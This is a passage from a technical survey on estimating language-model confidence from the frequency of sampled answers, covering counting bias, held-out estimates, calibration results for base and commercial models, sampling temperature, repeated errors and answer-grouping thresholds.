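If a model gives each of two answers with probability 0.5, ten samples will usually split unevenly, which puts the top frequency above 0.5. The top frequency averages about 0.62 with ten samples, 0.56 with 50 and 0.54 with 100. The bias is larger when the answers are more scattered. With ten answers at probability 0.1 each, the top frequency in ten samples averages about 0.27. The bias nearly disappears when one answer is much more likely than the others, because that answer is almost always the most frequent in the sample. With probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the average for ten samples is 0.71.

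In any set of samples, the largest group is at least as large as the group for the answer the model is most likely to give. That answer's frequency averages to its true probability, so the largest group's frequency averages to at least that probability. Economists call this kind of effect the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

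This bias can make a calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose the correct answer is always one of the two equally likely answers. A confidence of 0.5 would then match the accuracy. With ten samples per question, however, the average confidence is 0.62 while the top answer is still right half the time, so the counting bias alone produces an ECE of 0.12.

### Choosing on one half, measuring on the other

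Wang and colleagues studied a remedy as part of Sem-ECE, their framework for measuring calibration on open-ended questions. They split the samples into two blocks, choose the largest answer group in the first block, and use that answer's frequency in the second block as the confidence. If block A has n samples and block B has m, the two estimates are

ĉ₁ = max_k f_A(k)  (same samples)

ĉ₂ = f_B(k̂), where k̂ is the largest group in A  (held-out samples)

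Block B played no part in choosing k̂, so its frequency for that answer is right on average. But the first block sometimes picks the wrong group. When it does, ĉ₂ measures an answer that is less likely than the model's true favourite, and it can never pick one that is more likely. Averaged over many repetitions, ĉ₂ is therefore too low. If c* is the probability of the most likely answer, then

E[ĉ₂] ≤ c* ≤ E[ĉ₁]

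The following table shows the average estimates for a model that has two possible answers and is sampled ten times. The held-out method uses five samples to choose an answer and the other five to measure its frequency.

| True top probability | Same samples (ĉ₁) | Held-out samples (ĉ₂) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| 0.7 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

The held-out estimate is unbiased for an even split, because the answers are equally frequent and it doesn't matter which one is picked. When the favourite's true frequency is 0.7, the estimate is much worse than the ordinary top frequency, because five samples are too few to find the favourite reliably. It is also noisier, because it uses only half the samples to measure the frequency. Wang and colleagues reduced the noise by averaging over ten random splits of the same 50 answers, but averaging doesn't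 remove the bias.

Both biases shrink as samples accumulate. For a question with K possible answers, Wang and colleagues bound either one by

|E[ĉᵢ] − c*| ≤ min{ C√(log(2K) / 2n), (K − 1) exp(−nΔ² / 2s) }

Here Δ is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely answers, s is their sum, and C is a constant. The first term falls as 1/√n regardless of the gap. The second falls exponentially, but slowly when the gap is narrow. With two answers and 50 samples, the second term is about 0.0001 for a gap of 0.6 and 0.78 for a gap of 0.1.

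They also prove that the ECE computed from either estimate converges to the same value:

Sem₁-ECE → ECE* and Sem₂-ECE → ECE* as n, m → ∞

ECE* is the calibration error we would measure if we knew the true probability of the model producing its most likely answer to each question. It can be above zero because a model can consistently give the same wrong answer.

The two estimates differ mainly on questions where the gap between the leading answers is small. In theory, the gap has to be below about 0.2 with 50 samples and six or seven possible answers. On these questions the held-out method lowers the confidence, which reduces the ECE if the model is overconfident, as the models in the study were, and increases it if the model is underconfident. The held-out ECE is closer to ECE* than the ordinary estimate is when the gap is below about 0.087. Between 0.087 and 0.2 it is further away, because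 its downward bias is larger than the ordinary estimate's bias.

Wang and colleagues tested the theory on 50 answers per question from five commercial models on three benchmarks. For questions with a small gap, the difference between the two ECEs should shrink as 1/√n, which gives a line with a slope of −0.50 on logarithmic axes. The fitted slopes were within 0.08 of that on all three benchmarks. The predicted size of the difference was also roughly right. For questions with a gap near 0.087, the theory predicted 0.047 and the measured values were 0.053 to 0.055. These tests support the account of how the two estimates differ, but they can't show how far either one is from ECE*, which nobody can observe directly.

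Over all questions, the choice of estimate changed the ECE by less than 0.02 for every combination of model and benchmark, while the ECEs ranged from 0.17 to 0.69. With 50 samples, therefore, counting bias explains only a small part of the miscalibration in these models.

### What more samples buy

Ranking answers takes far fewer samples than estimating their probabilities, because a rough frequency usually shows whether the model gives nearly the same answer every time or many different ones. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *ConU*, combined frequency with similarity between answers and reached an AUROC of 0.81 on TriviaQA with only four samples from Llama 3 8B. *Functional Entropy* (2026) groups programs by what they do when run. For Python, its AUROC with five samples was within 0.01 to 0.02 of its AUROC with ten for most models. In *Code-MUE* (2026), also on code, cutting the samples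 from 100 to 25 lowered the AUROC only from 0.782 to 0.765.

Other scores need more samples. *Self-Consistency Boosts Calibration for Math Reasoning* (2024) compared several scores computed from the same answers of Mixtral, an older open model. The score based on the number of answer groups needed a larger sample to become well calibrated. A single stray answer adds a group to that count but changes the top frequency by at most 1/M.

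Extra samples do not always improve the ranking either. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* found that AUROC generally rose with sample size for Qwen3-4B, but *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) varied the number of samples from 3 to 20 and found no consistent improvement across datasets. A likely reason is that measuring agreement more precisely can't help on questions where agreement is unrelated to correctness. Consistent with this, *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) found almost no gain from additional samples when the AUROC was already close to 0.5.

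The number of samples needed to find the model's most likely answer depends on the gap in probability, Δ, between that answer and the next most likely one. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) proves that 2 log(1/δ) / Δ² samples are enough for the most likely answer to win the vote with probability at least 1 − δ. For a 95% chance, that is 24 samples if the gap is 0.5 and about 600 if it is 0.1. On most questions the vote settles with fewer than 600. In Bay and Yearick's analysis of Llama-3.2-1B, the accuracy of the most common answer levelled off at 0.45 by about 64 samples, while the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the samples kept rising, reaching 0.88 at 256.

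When a model's most probable answer is wrong, taking more samples makes the vote less likely to be correct. If a model gives the correct answer with probability 0.3 and one wrong answer with probability 0.5, a single sample is right 30% of the time, but a vote over many samples is almost never right. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting lowered the accuracy of small models on most of the hard science problems it tested. Users can't detect this from the confidence score, which settles near 0.5 with a smaller standard error as samples are added.

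Each sample requires a full model response, and the number of pairs to compare grows with the square of M, reaching 1,225 for 50 samples. To reduce the number of samples, Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, start with a probability distribution over the possible values of the semantic entropy, update it after each sample, and stop when its variance is small enough, so hard questions get more samples than easy ones. Their method matched the AUROC of ordinary semantic entropy with 59% of the samples, but it also needed token probabilities.

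Measuring calibration over a whole benchmark also means dividing the model calls between questions and samples per question. *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs* (2025) recommends making both roughly proportional to the square root of the total number of calls, so 10,000 calls might cover 100 questions with 100 samples each. For estimating average accuracy, Bay and Yearick recommend only about two samples per question, because questions differ so much in difficulty that a new question is more informative than a repeat. Measuring calibration requires a split between these two. With two samples per question, the top frequency can only be 0.5 or 1, and with 100 questions spread over ten bins, each bin has only about ten.

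## How closely does frequency track accuracy?

Taking enough samples makes counting error small, but it doesn't guarantee that answers with a top frequency of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. In recent tests, commercial models' accuracy was much lower than their top frequencies. Frequency matches accuracy more closely in base models, which have only learned to predict the next token of existing text, at least when they answer without reasoning first.

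### Early measurements

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced SimpleQA in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* and used it to test frequency as a confidence score. They asked GPT-4o, o1-preview and the smaller versions of both each question 100 times at a temperature of 1. They grouped the answers by string matching and sorted the questions into 30 bins by how often the most common answer appeared. Accuracy rose with frequency for every model, and for o1-preview the two were roughly equal. The confidence the same models stated in words was consistently too high.

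SimpleQA is a harsh test of calibration because its annotators kept a question only if at least one of four responses, mostly from GPT-4 models, was wrong. Suppose GPT-4 were perfectly calibrated, so that answers with a frequency of 0.9 were right 90% of the time. When such an answer is right, all four responses are right with probability 0.9⁴ = 0.66, so the annotator keeps only 34% of these questions. When it is wrong, the annotator keeps nearly all of them. Among the questions kept, answers with a frequency of 0.9 are therefore right only 76% of the time. The effect should be weaker for models whose mistakes differ from GPT-4's.

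Wrong reference answers also make a model look overconfident. Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of their questions had problems, which is too few to explain a gap of 20 or 30 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cite noisy and incorrect labels among their reasons for building a cleaned set of 1,000 questions. String matching has the opposite effect, because counting different wordings of an answer separately can only lower the top frequency. o1-preview might therefore have looked less well calibrated if the researchers had grouped its answers by meaning.

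In *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models on nine datasets of reasoning problems. Scores based on agreement between samples had a lower calibration error than existing methods of correcting confidence after the fact. Calibration improved with model size, with the number of samples, and when the model wrote an explanation before its answer. Instruction tuning, which is further training to follow requests, made good calibration harder to achieve.

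### How next-token training could produce calibration

Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a base model's answer frequencies can come to match its accuracy as a by-product of training, even though nobody trains the model for this. Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which for a whole answer is −log p(s | x), where *s* is the answer in the training text. The loss is large when the model gave that answer a low probability.

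A model is overconfident if, on questions where its largest answer group has a probability of 0.7, that group is right only 60% of the time. It would help to multiply the probability of every string in the largest group by the same factor on all such questions, then rescale so that the probabilities for each question add up to one.

p′(s | x) ∝ p(s | x) × e^τ if s is in the largest group

p′(s | x) ∝ p(s | x) otherwise

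With e^τ = 0.643, the group's probability falls from 0.7 to 0.6. The part of the loss that depends on the choice of group falls on average from −0.6 log 0.7 − 0.4 log 0.3 = 0.696 to −0.6 log 0.6 − 0.4 log 0.4 = 0.673. Miscalibration therefore raises the loss, and training favors correcting the error.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that this holds in general. A model's top-group probabilities are perfectly calibrated on a set of questions if and only if no adjustment of this kind can lower its average loss on that set. The size of the adjustment may depend only on the model's confidence. The proof covers any rule for grouping answers, so a model can be calibrated under one rule and miscalibrated under another.

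The theorem leaves open whether a trained model has actually made these adjustments. One difficulty is that the model writes one token at a time, while the adjustment applies to whole answers. Let g(t) be the probability that the finished answer will fall in the largest group if the next token is *t*. The adjusted model must then choose its next token with probability

p′(t) ∝ p(t) × (1 + (e^τ − 1) × g(t))

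Suppose the largest group means Paris and the model is about to write its first word. Starting with "Paris" makes g equal to 1, starting with "London" makes it 0, and starting with "It's" leaves it at 0.7. With e^τ = 0.643, the three words get factors of 0.64, 1 and 0.75. To apply the right factor to "It's", the model needs an internal estimate of how likely it is to name Paris before it has named any city. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit added to the model could make the adjustment given these probabilities.

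The rest of the argument is conjecture. It assumes that pretraining makes every improvement that is easy to learn, and that the adjustment is easy to learn whenever the model can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. An earlier theorem about neural networks partly supports the first assumption, but neither is proven for language models. The theory also concerns questions like those in the training data, so Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect it to hold on TruthfulQA, a test built around common human misconceptions.

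The model must predict its own behaviour, which is easier than finding the right answer. A model could learn that it says "Canberra" 60% of the time and "Sydney" 40% of the time without being able to tell which is correct. One can therefore test its predictions without an answer key, by comparing them with how often it gives each answer.

### Base models, preference training and reasoning

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these ideas in more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from TriviaQA, SimpleQA, GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2, a collection of mostly competition-level math problems. Each prompt contained five examples that showed the model whether to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for math only, with a chain of thought. The researchers sampled 50 responses per question at temperature 1 and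 measured calibration with a smoothed version of the ECE, which avoids sharp boundaries between bins.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. This held on all four datasets, even for models with under a billion parameters. The more accurate base models were no better calibrated than the others. Whether they answered in a phrase or a sentence made little difference, as one would expect if calibration depends on predicting the meaning of an answer rather than its wording. The good results on SimpleQA show that selecting its questions against GPT-4 doesn't prevent other models from being calibrated on them.

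Instruction-tuned versions of the models were often overconfident. To find out which part of their training was responsible, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three models from one lineage:

- Mistral-7B, the base model;
- a version with supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same cross-entropy loss on example responses;
- a version with additional direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to favour the preferred one.

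The DPO model was clearly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. All three models come from one lineage, which is limited evidence for a general claim, but the comparison rules out model size as the cause of the difference.

The difference between the losses explains why models are usually overconfident rather than underconfident. For example, a model's best answer to some type of question might be right 70% of the time, and a second answer right the other 30%. Under cross-entropy, the average loss is 1.39 if the model gives the best answer a probability of 0.99, but 0.61 if the probability is 0.7. If training instead gives one point for each correct response, a model that gives its best answer with probability q earns 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) points on average. That is highest at q = 1, so the reward pushes the model towards giving the same answer every time, even though that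 answer is still right only 70% of the time. Preference training doesn't always reward correctness so directly, but it also lacks cross-entropy's penalty for probabilities that don't match accuracy.

Chain-of-thought prompting made base models underconfident on both math datasets. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned before answering were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2. The underconfidence arises because the scored answer is the one that wins a vote among the samples. If each chain of thought reaches the right answer with probability 0.6 and the errors are scattered over many numbers, the right answer wins a vote of 50 samples almost every time, so accuracy is close to 1 while the top frequency stays near 0.6. That frequency would be the correct confidence for a single response chosen at random, but it is far too low for the winning answer.

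The theory explains why training fails to remove this underconfidence, though it doesn't predict the underconfidence itself. A model usually can't predict its answer to a hard problem before working through it, so it has no basis for adjusting its first tokens. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this by training small add-ons to five Qwen2.5 base models. The add-ons had to answer GSM8K problems immediately, giving each answer as often as the original model eventually did. The further an add-on was from matching those frequencies, the worse calibrated the original model was. The evidence covers only 15 combinations of model and answer style, and the large errors came from the chain-of-thought combinations and the smallest model's full-sentence answers, so the result partly restates the difference between reasoning and answering directly.

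Lyu and colleagues found that explanations improve calibration, which seems to conflict with these results. Both findings could be true if reasoning raises the accuracy of the vote relative to its frequency, since that would worsen the calibration of a model that was well calibrated and improve that of an overconfident one. The same effect may have contributed to the good calibration of o1-preview, a reasoning model, on SimpleQA.

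### Five commercial models in 2026

Most people use chatbots that have gone through post-training, so there is no theoretical reason to expect them to be calibrated. Wang and colleagues measured the calibration of five commercial models on SimpleQA, on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has expert-level questions from many disciplines, and on PopQA, which asks about little-known people, places and works. For each question, they had GPT-5.4 group 50 responses by meaning. They then compared the top frequency and the held-out frequency with the tested model's stated confidence, which is the average of the percentages it gave in its responses. The last three columns give the ECE of each score.

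| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy | Stated | Top frequency | Held-out frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-5.4 | 0.336 | 0.515 | 0.198 | 0.179 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.482 | 0.203 | 0.353 | 0.345 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.609 | 0.377 | 0.181 | 0.172 |
| | Grok 4.20 | 0.229 | 0.606 | 0.365 | 0.349 |
| | Mistral Large | 0.260 | 0.602 | 0.522 | 0.512 |
| HLE | GPT-5.4 | 0.101 | 0.680 | 0.470 | 0.452 |
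| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.205 | 0.456 | 0.457 | 0.440 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.151 | 0.792 | 0.536 | 0.523 |
| | Grok 4.20 | 0.069 | 0.732 | 0.598 | 0.584 |
| | Mistral Large | 0.053 | 0.814 | 0.687 | 0.675 |
| PopQA | GPT-5.4 | 0.399 | 0.376 | 0.272 | 0.261 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.505 | 0.277 | 0.397 | 0.389 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.508 | 0.459 | 0.313 | 0.307 |
| | Grok 4.20 | 0.409 | 0.431 | 0.313 | 0.302 |
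| | Mistral Large | 0.389 | 0.472 | 0.480 | 0.474 |

Held-out frequency had the lowest ECE in 12 of the 15 cases, and stated confidence had the lowest in the other three. The ordinary top frequency beat stated confidence in 11 cases. It narrowly missed a twelfth, Claude on HLE, where its ECE was 0.001 higher. Even the best ECE in the table, 0.172, means that confidence and accuracy differ by 17 percentage points on average, so frequency was not well calibrated.

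The problem is clearest for Claude Opus 4.6 on SimpleQA, where its average top frequency was 0.835 but its accuracy was only 0.482. This gap of 0.353 equals its ECE, which is possible only if the errors in different bins never cancel, so Claude was overconfident at practically every level of agreement. Its stated confidence was closer to its accuracy, with an ECE of 0.203. On PopQA, stated confidence also had a lower ECE than frequency for Claude and, by 0.001, for Mistral Large. Wang and colleagues attribute all three results to high agreement combined with low accuracy. In such cases, a stated confidence that reflects some doubt is closer to the model's accuracy than its sampling frequency is.

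When the study's program found no percentage in a response, it recorded a stated confidence of 100%. For an overconfident model this can only increase the ECE of stated confidence, so some of frequency's advantage may come from formatting failures. The Claude results also cover fewer questions, with 499 on PopQA compared with about 2,000 for each other model. This makes it unsafe to rank the models, although the three scores for any one model come from the same questions.

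The ECEs in the table may not apply to the newer models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released. A later paper, *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026), also compares sampling with stated confidence, but on the older GPT-4.1 family and Llama 4 Maverick. It adds evidence on ranking, which the ECE doesn't measure.

### Ranking by frequency, stated confidence and token probability

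Mbacke and colleagues drew 20 responses per question at a temperature of 1 and computed three scores, including semantic entropy, for how much the responses varied in meaning. The table gives the AUROC of stated confidence, then the AUROC of the best of the three sampling scores. Natural Questions consists of real Google searches, while SciQ and CommonsenseQA are multiple-choice tests.

| Model | SimpleQA | Natural Questions | SciQ | CommonsenseQA |
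|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.632 / 0.769 | 0.715 / 0.709 | 0.895 / 0.653 | 0.743 / 0.645 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.640 / 0.790 | 0.703 / 0.725 | 0.837 / 0.702 | 0.697 / 0.648 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.644 / 0.725 | 0.734 / 0.751 | 0.769 / 0.719 | 0.626 / 0.693 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.624 / 0.778 | 0.727 / 0.762 | 0.853 / 0.580 | not tested |

Sampling ranked answers better than stated confidence for every model on SimpleQA and for three of the four on Natural Questions. Stated confidence did better in six of the seven multiple-choice results, sometimes by a wide margin, even though sampling had the advantage of using the best of three scores. This is probably because a model choosing among four or five options often picks the same one every time, so many right and wrong answers get the same score. A model guessing on an open-ended question has many more possible answers, so its samples can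 vary more.

For multiple-choice questions, token probabilities are the more natural comparison, because the whole answer can be a single token. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) had already found such probabilities well calibrated when the model chose among lettered options. Yang and Liu (2025), in *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings*, asked whether frequencies could replace them. They drew 20 one-token answers per question at a temperature of 1 from six open models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, and computed the entropy of the answers in two ways, from the model's probabilities and from the counts. These are the average AUROCs:

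| Dataset | Token probabilities | Frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.661 | 0.673 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 0.654 | 0.658 |
| MedMCQA (medicine) | 0.618 | 0.626 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 0.599 | 0.598 |

Yang and Liu conclude that frequency generally does better, but the differences are at most 0.012, and there is reason to doubt that the advantage is real. When an answer is one token and the temperature is 1, its frequency is an estimate of its token probability, and the two entropies converge as the number of samples grows. Twenty samples can't contain information about the model's distribution that the exact probabilities lack. Counting samples loses little, though, which is useful when an interface hides the probabilities. Neither score ranked these small models' answers well, and for Llama 3.2 1B both were close to chance on all four datasets.

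For longer answers, likelihood and sampling frequency are no longer equivalent, because the probability of one string is no longer the probability of its meaning. On unambiguous items from Natural Questions, *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (2023) found that the likelihood of an answer and the number of times it recurred both worked fairly well as confidence scores. Sampling tended to help more on ambiguous questions. An ambiguous question may have several answers that are each right under some reading, which repeated sampling can reveal but the likelihood of one answer can't.

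### Temperature

All these frequencies depend on the sampling temperature. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled only at a temperature of 1, and their theory applies only at that temperature, because training fits the model's unmodified probabilities to the data. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 a base model gives two one-word answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and that the likelier answer is right 70% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, that answer's probability rises to 0.84, but it is still right only 70% of the time, so the calibrated model has become overconfident by 14 percentage points. At a temperature of 2, the probability falls to 0.60 and the model is underconfident.

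Raising the temperature might correct an overconfident model, but it has the least effect where overconfidence is most extreme. If a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.9999 and a right one with probability 0.0001, doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 only lowers the wrong answer's probability to 0.99, so the samples will still nearly always agree.

Temperature also changes how many errors appear to be consistent. Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent errors using 15 samples per question at a temperature of 0.5. If two possible one-word answers have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1, all 15 samples will match the first answer 3.5% of the time. At 0.5, the first answer's probability rises to 0.94, and all 15 samples will match it 40% of the time. Some of the errors they counted would therefore probably have varied at a higher temperature, and their counts aren't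 comparable with agreement rates measured at 1.

### Errors that repeat

Frequency overstates accuracy mainly because the models often repeat the same wrong answer. Counting bias is small with 50 samples, and grading mistakes are too rare to produce gaps like those in the commercial models.

A common reply is that frequency can be useful without being calibrated, as long as right answers tend to have higher frequencies than wrong ones. There is good evidence that they do. In *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, Xiao et al. (2025) tested this tendency on eight datasets covering question answering, summarization and the translation of questions into database queries, and found that it held widely. The AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.79 that Mbacke and colleagues report for SimpleQA also support it, and stated confidence was little better than chance on the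 same questions.

However, semantic entropy detects some kinds of error much better than others, which an average over all questions doesn't show. Across the four models that Tan and colleagues tested on SciQ and TriviaQA, it had AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied between samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent errors, where it is bound to fail because the samples agree. Two scores that don't rely on agreement generally did better on the self-consistent errors. The probability that the model assigned to "True" when asked whether its answer was right had AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.75 and beat semantic entropy in seven of eight cases. A small classifier trained on the model's internal activity reached 0.75 to 0.86. The model therefore contains some information about these errors that can't be detected from disagreement between samples.

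This matters more when a larger share of a model's errors are self-consistent. If its wrong answers mostly vary between samples, ranking by frequency will catch most of them. Claude Opus 4.6 was so overconfident on SimpleQA that many of its wrong answers must have had high frequencies. A user who accepted only its high-frequency answers would still accept many errors.

One can also recalibrate the frequencies on questions with known answers. Mbacke and colleagues tested a more elaborate version. They trained a simple classifier to predict whether an answer was correct from the sampling scores and the model's record on similar questions. For GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, the classifier's ECE was 0.040, compared with 0.325 for stated confidence and 0.183 for stated confidence after rescaling. The AUROC rose only from 0.769 for the best sampling score to 0.782 for the classifier, and for GPT-4.1-mini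 it fell from 0.790 to 0.786. Recalibration brought these models' confidence scores much closer to their actual accuracy, but on SimpleQA it did little to improve on sampling at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

Sampling still improved the classifier enough to justify generating extra responses. When Mbacke and colleagues replaced the sampling scores with stated confidence, so that the classifier needed only one response per question, its AUROC for GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA fell to 0.667 and its ECE rose to 0.088.

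Consistent errors limit what recalibration can do. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with a top frequency of 1, and 60 of the answers are right. Recalibration correctly changes the score from 1 to 0.6, but every answer gets the same score, so it can't be used to separate the 60 right answers from the 40 wrong ones. A user who needs answers that are 90% reliable would have to reject them all. The new score also depends on the questions used to fit it. If the model then answers questions on a harder subject, and only 30 of 100 unanimous answers are right, a score of 0.6 is twice as high as it should be. The top frequency is still 1, so it doesn't show the drop in accuracy.

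## How does the grouping threshold change confidence and calibration?

Raising the grouping threshold τ usually lowers confidence, because it splits answers that shared a group. Accuracy may also change, since a different answer can become the most frequent. The calibration error depends on both, so a higher τ can reduce or increase it even though the model and the sampled answers stay the same.

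### The basic effect

Suppose that a stricter τ only splits existing answer groups and never puts two samples together that were apart before. Each strict group then lies inside a loose one, so it can't be larger than the largest loose group. For two thresholds τ₁ < τ₂, this gives

top frequency at τ₂ ≤ top frequency at τ₁

number of groups at τ₂ ≥ number of groups at τ₁

Splitting a group of answers can't lower semantic entropy. When a group of frequency f splits into parts of frequency f₁ and f₂, the term −f log f becomes −f₁ log f₁ − f₂ log f₂, which is larger because smaller frequencies have more negative logarithms.

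Connected components follow this rule because raising τ can only remove links between samples. Hierarchical clustering with single, average or complete linkage also follows it, because changing τ only cuts the same tree at a different height. A tree for ten samples has nine merges, so the top frequency falls at most nine times as τ rises.

The effect of the threshold depends on how much the model's wording varies. If a model writes the identical string ten times, its top frequency is 1 at every τ. If it writes ten different sentences that all name Canberra, the top frequency can be anything from 1 down to 0.1, depending on τ. Changing the threshold therefore alters the scores for some questions much more than others, because of differences in wording rather than in the answers given.

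*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same two effects when a language model makes mistakes in grouping answers. The confidence score falls when the model separates equivalent answers and rises when it merges different ones. The paper cites audits by Lamb and colleagues, which found that such grouping was about 94% accurate on short factual questions and that most of the errors were failures to group long-winded refusals together. Those errors can also change which answer comes out on top. Suppose 20 samples contain eight refusals, seven answers of "1969" and five scattered dates. If the refusals form one group, the top response is that the model doesn't know, but if they are split into small groups, the top answer becomes "1969" with a confidence of 0.35.

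### Where greedy grouping breaks the rule

Greedy grouping compares each answer only with the first member of a group, so it can put samples together under a stricter threshold that a looser one kept apart. Take four answers, sampled in the order a, b, c, d, with these similarities:

| | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| b | | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| c | | | 0.60 |

At τ = 0.7, b joins a. Answers c and d are close to b, but b is already in a's group and can't start its own, and c and d are too different from each other to match. The groups are {a, b}, {c} and {d}, and the top frequency is 0.5. At τ = 0.8, b no longer matches a, so it starts its own group, and c and d both join it. The groups are {a} and {b, c, d}. The stricter threshold raises the top frequency from 0.5 to 0.75, reduces the number of groups from three to two, and lowers the semantic entropy from 1.04 to 0.56.

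Other algorithms give different results for the same four answers:

| Algorithm | Top frequency at τ = 0.7 | Top frequency at τ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, order a, b, c, d | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Greedy, average over all orders | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Connected components | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Hierarchical, average linkage | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Hierarchical, complete linkage | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Of the 24 possible orders, the stricter threshold raises the greedy top frequency in two, lowers it in six and leaves it unchanged in 16. Such increases probably have little effect on average confidence over a large benchmark, but a user who tightens τ to be more cautious about a single question may get a higher confidence score.

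### The grouping threshold and the matching rule

The grouping threshold determines an answer's confidence, and the rule for comparing the answer with the reference determines whether it counts as correct. Researchers often set the two separately. Azizi groups answers at a cosine similarity of 0.7 but accepts a match with the reference if the similarity is above 0.4 or the two texts share enough words. In *ConU*, Wang and colleagues grade answers with a sentence-similarity model and a cutoff of 0.7. Nakkiran and colleagues apply one function to both the sampled answers and the reference, so changing it affects both confidence and accuracy.

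Suppose a model is asked when the first Moon landing took place and answers "July 1969" in 50% of its samples, "1969" in 40% and "1972" in 10%. If the matching rule accepts either form of the right date, the answer is correct, and its confidence is 0.5 under strict grouping or 0.9 under looser grouping, which merges the two forms. If the matching rule requires the full date, "20 July 1969", the answer is marked wrong, but looser grouping still gives it a confidence of 0.9. A model therefore tends to look underconfident when strict grouping is combined with loose matching, and overconfident when loose grouping is combined with strict matching.

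Changing the matching rule alone can greatly affect measured calibration. If OPT-30B's average confidence on TriviaQA were 0.5, it would look almost perfectly calibrated overall under the loosest word-overlap rule Kuhn and colleagues reported, but overconfident by 11 percentage points under exact matching. Language model judges can also disagree about which answers match. Azizi had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite recheck 4,118 cases in which the matching rule had found no correct answer among one model's samples for a question. It found a match in 168, but a second judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with only 73 of those.

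Loosening both rules raises confidence and accuracy, and loosening them far enough makes any model look calibrated. If all answers to each question fall in one group and that group matches the reference, confidence and accuracy are both 1 and the ECE is zero. Something close to this happened when Azizi switched to the embedding model e5-large-v2 without changing the thresholds. The grouping failed, and the measured share of questions with a correct answer among the samples was 100% on all three datasets tested.

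The strictest threshold gives an ECE almost as low as the loosest. With 50 long samples per question and exact string matching for both grouping and grading, nearly every sample forms its own group and almost none matches the reference. Confidence is then 0.02 and accuracy is about zero, so the ECE is about 0.02. A low ECE is informative only if the grouping and grading rules agree reasonably well with human judgments of meaning.

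Very loose grouping also makes correctness hard to define. Wang and colleagues treat each answer group as a whole as either correct or incorrect, which works if its members mean the same thing. If a loose τ puts "July 1969" and "November 1969" together, the label depends on which member the program compares with the reference.

### Splitting the vote

The grouping threshold can change accuracy even when the matching rule is fixed, because it can change which answer wins. Suppose a model gives the correct answer in two wordings, with frequencies of 0.30 and 0.25, and a wrong answer with a frequency of 0.45. If τ is strict enough to separate the two wordings, the wrong answer wins with a confidence of 0.45. If τ is loose enough to merge them, the correct answer wins with a confidence of 0.55.

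Merging can also help a wrong answer. Suppose the correct answer has a frequency of 0.40 and two wordings of a wrong one have 0.35 and 0.25. The correct answer ranks first if the wordings are counted separately, but merging them gives the wrong answer 0.60. The merged grouping describes the model better, since the model does produce the wrong answer more often, but accuracy falls. The net effect on benchmark accuracy depends on whether the model's right or wrong answers vary more in wording.

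An answer with more than half the samples can't lose this way, because the other groups would have less than half even if they were all merged. This limits how much looser grouping could affect the results for Claude Opus 4.6 on SimpleQA, where the average top frequency was 0.835 and the accuracy was 0.482. At most 33% of the questions could have had a top frequency of 0.5 or less, since a larger share would have pulled the average below 0.835 even if every other question had a frequency of 1. If merging groups had corrected the top answer on all of those questions, accuracy would have been about 0.81, still below the average confidence. So under the same matching rule, excessive splitting can't explain the model's overconfidence.

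Stricter grouping would reduce that gap by lowering the confidence of right and wrong answers alike, not by detecting errors. The size of the drop would depend on how much the answers' wording varies. Tightening τ until average confidence equals accuracy could therefore still leave a score that reflects the model's style more than its knowledge.

### Calibration depends on the grouping

Whether calibration survives a change of grouping depends on how much of the distribution was calibrated to begin with.

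Let c be the list of frequencies c₁, c₂, … for the answers to a question. The whole distribution is calibrated if, among all questions with the same list, each answer is correct as often as its frequency says:

P(answer k is correct | c) = c_k for every k

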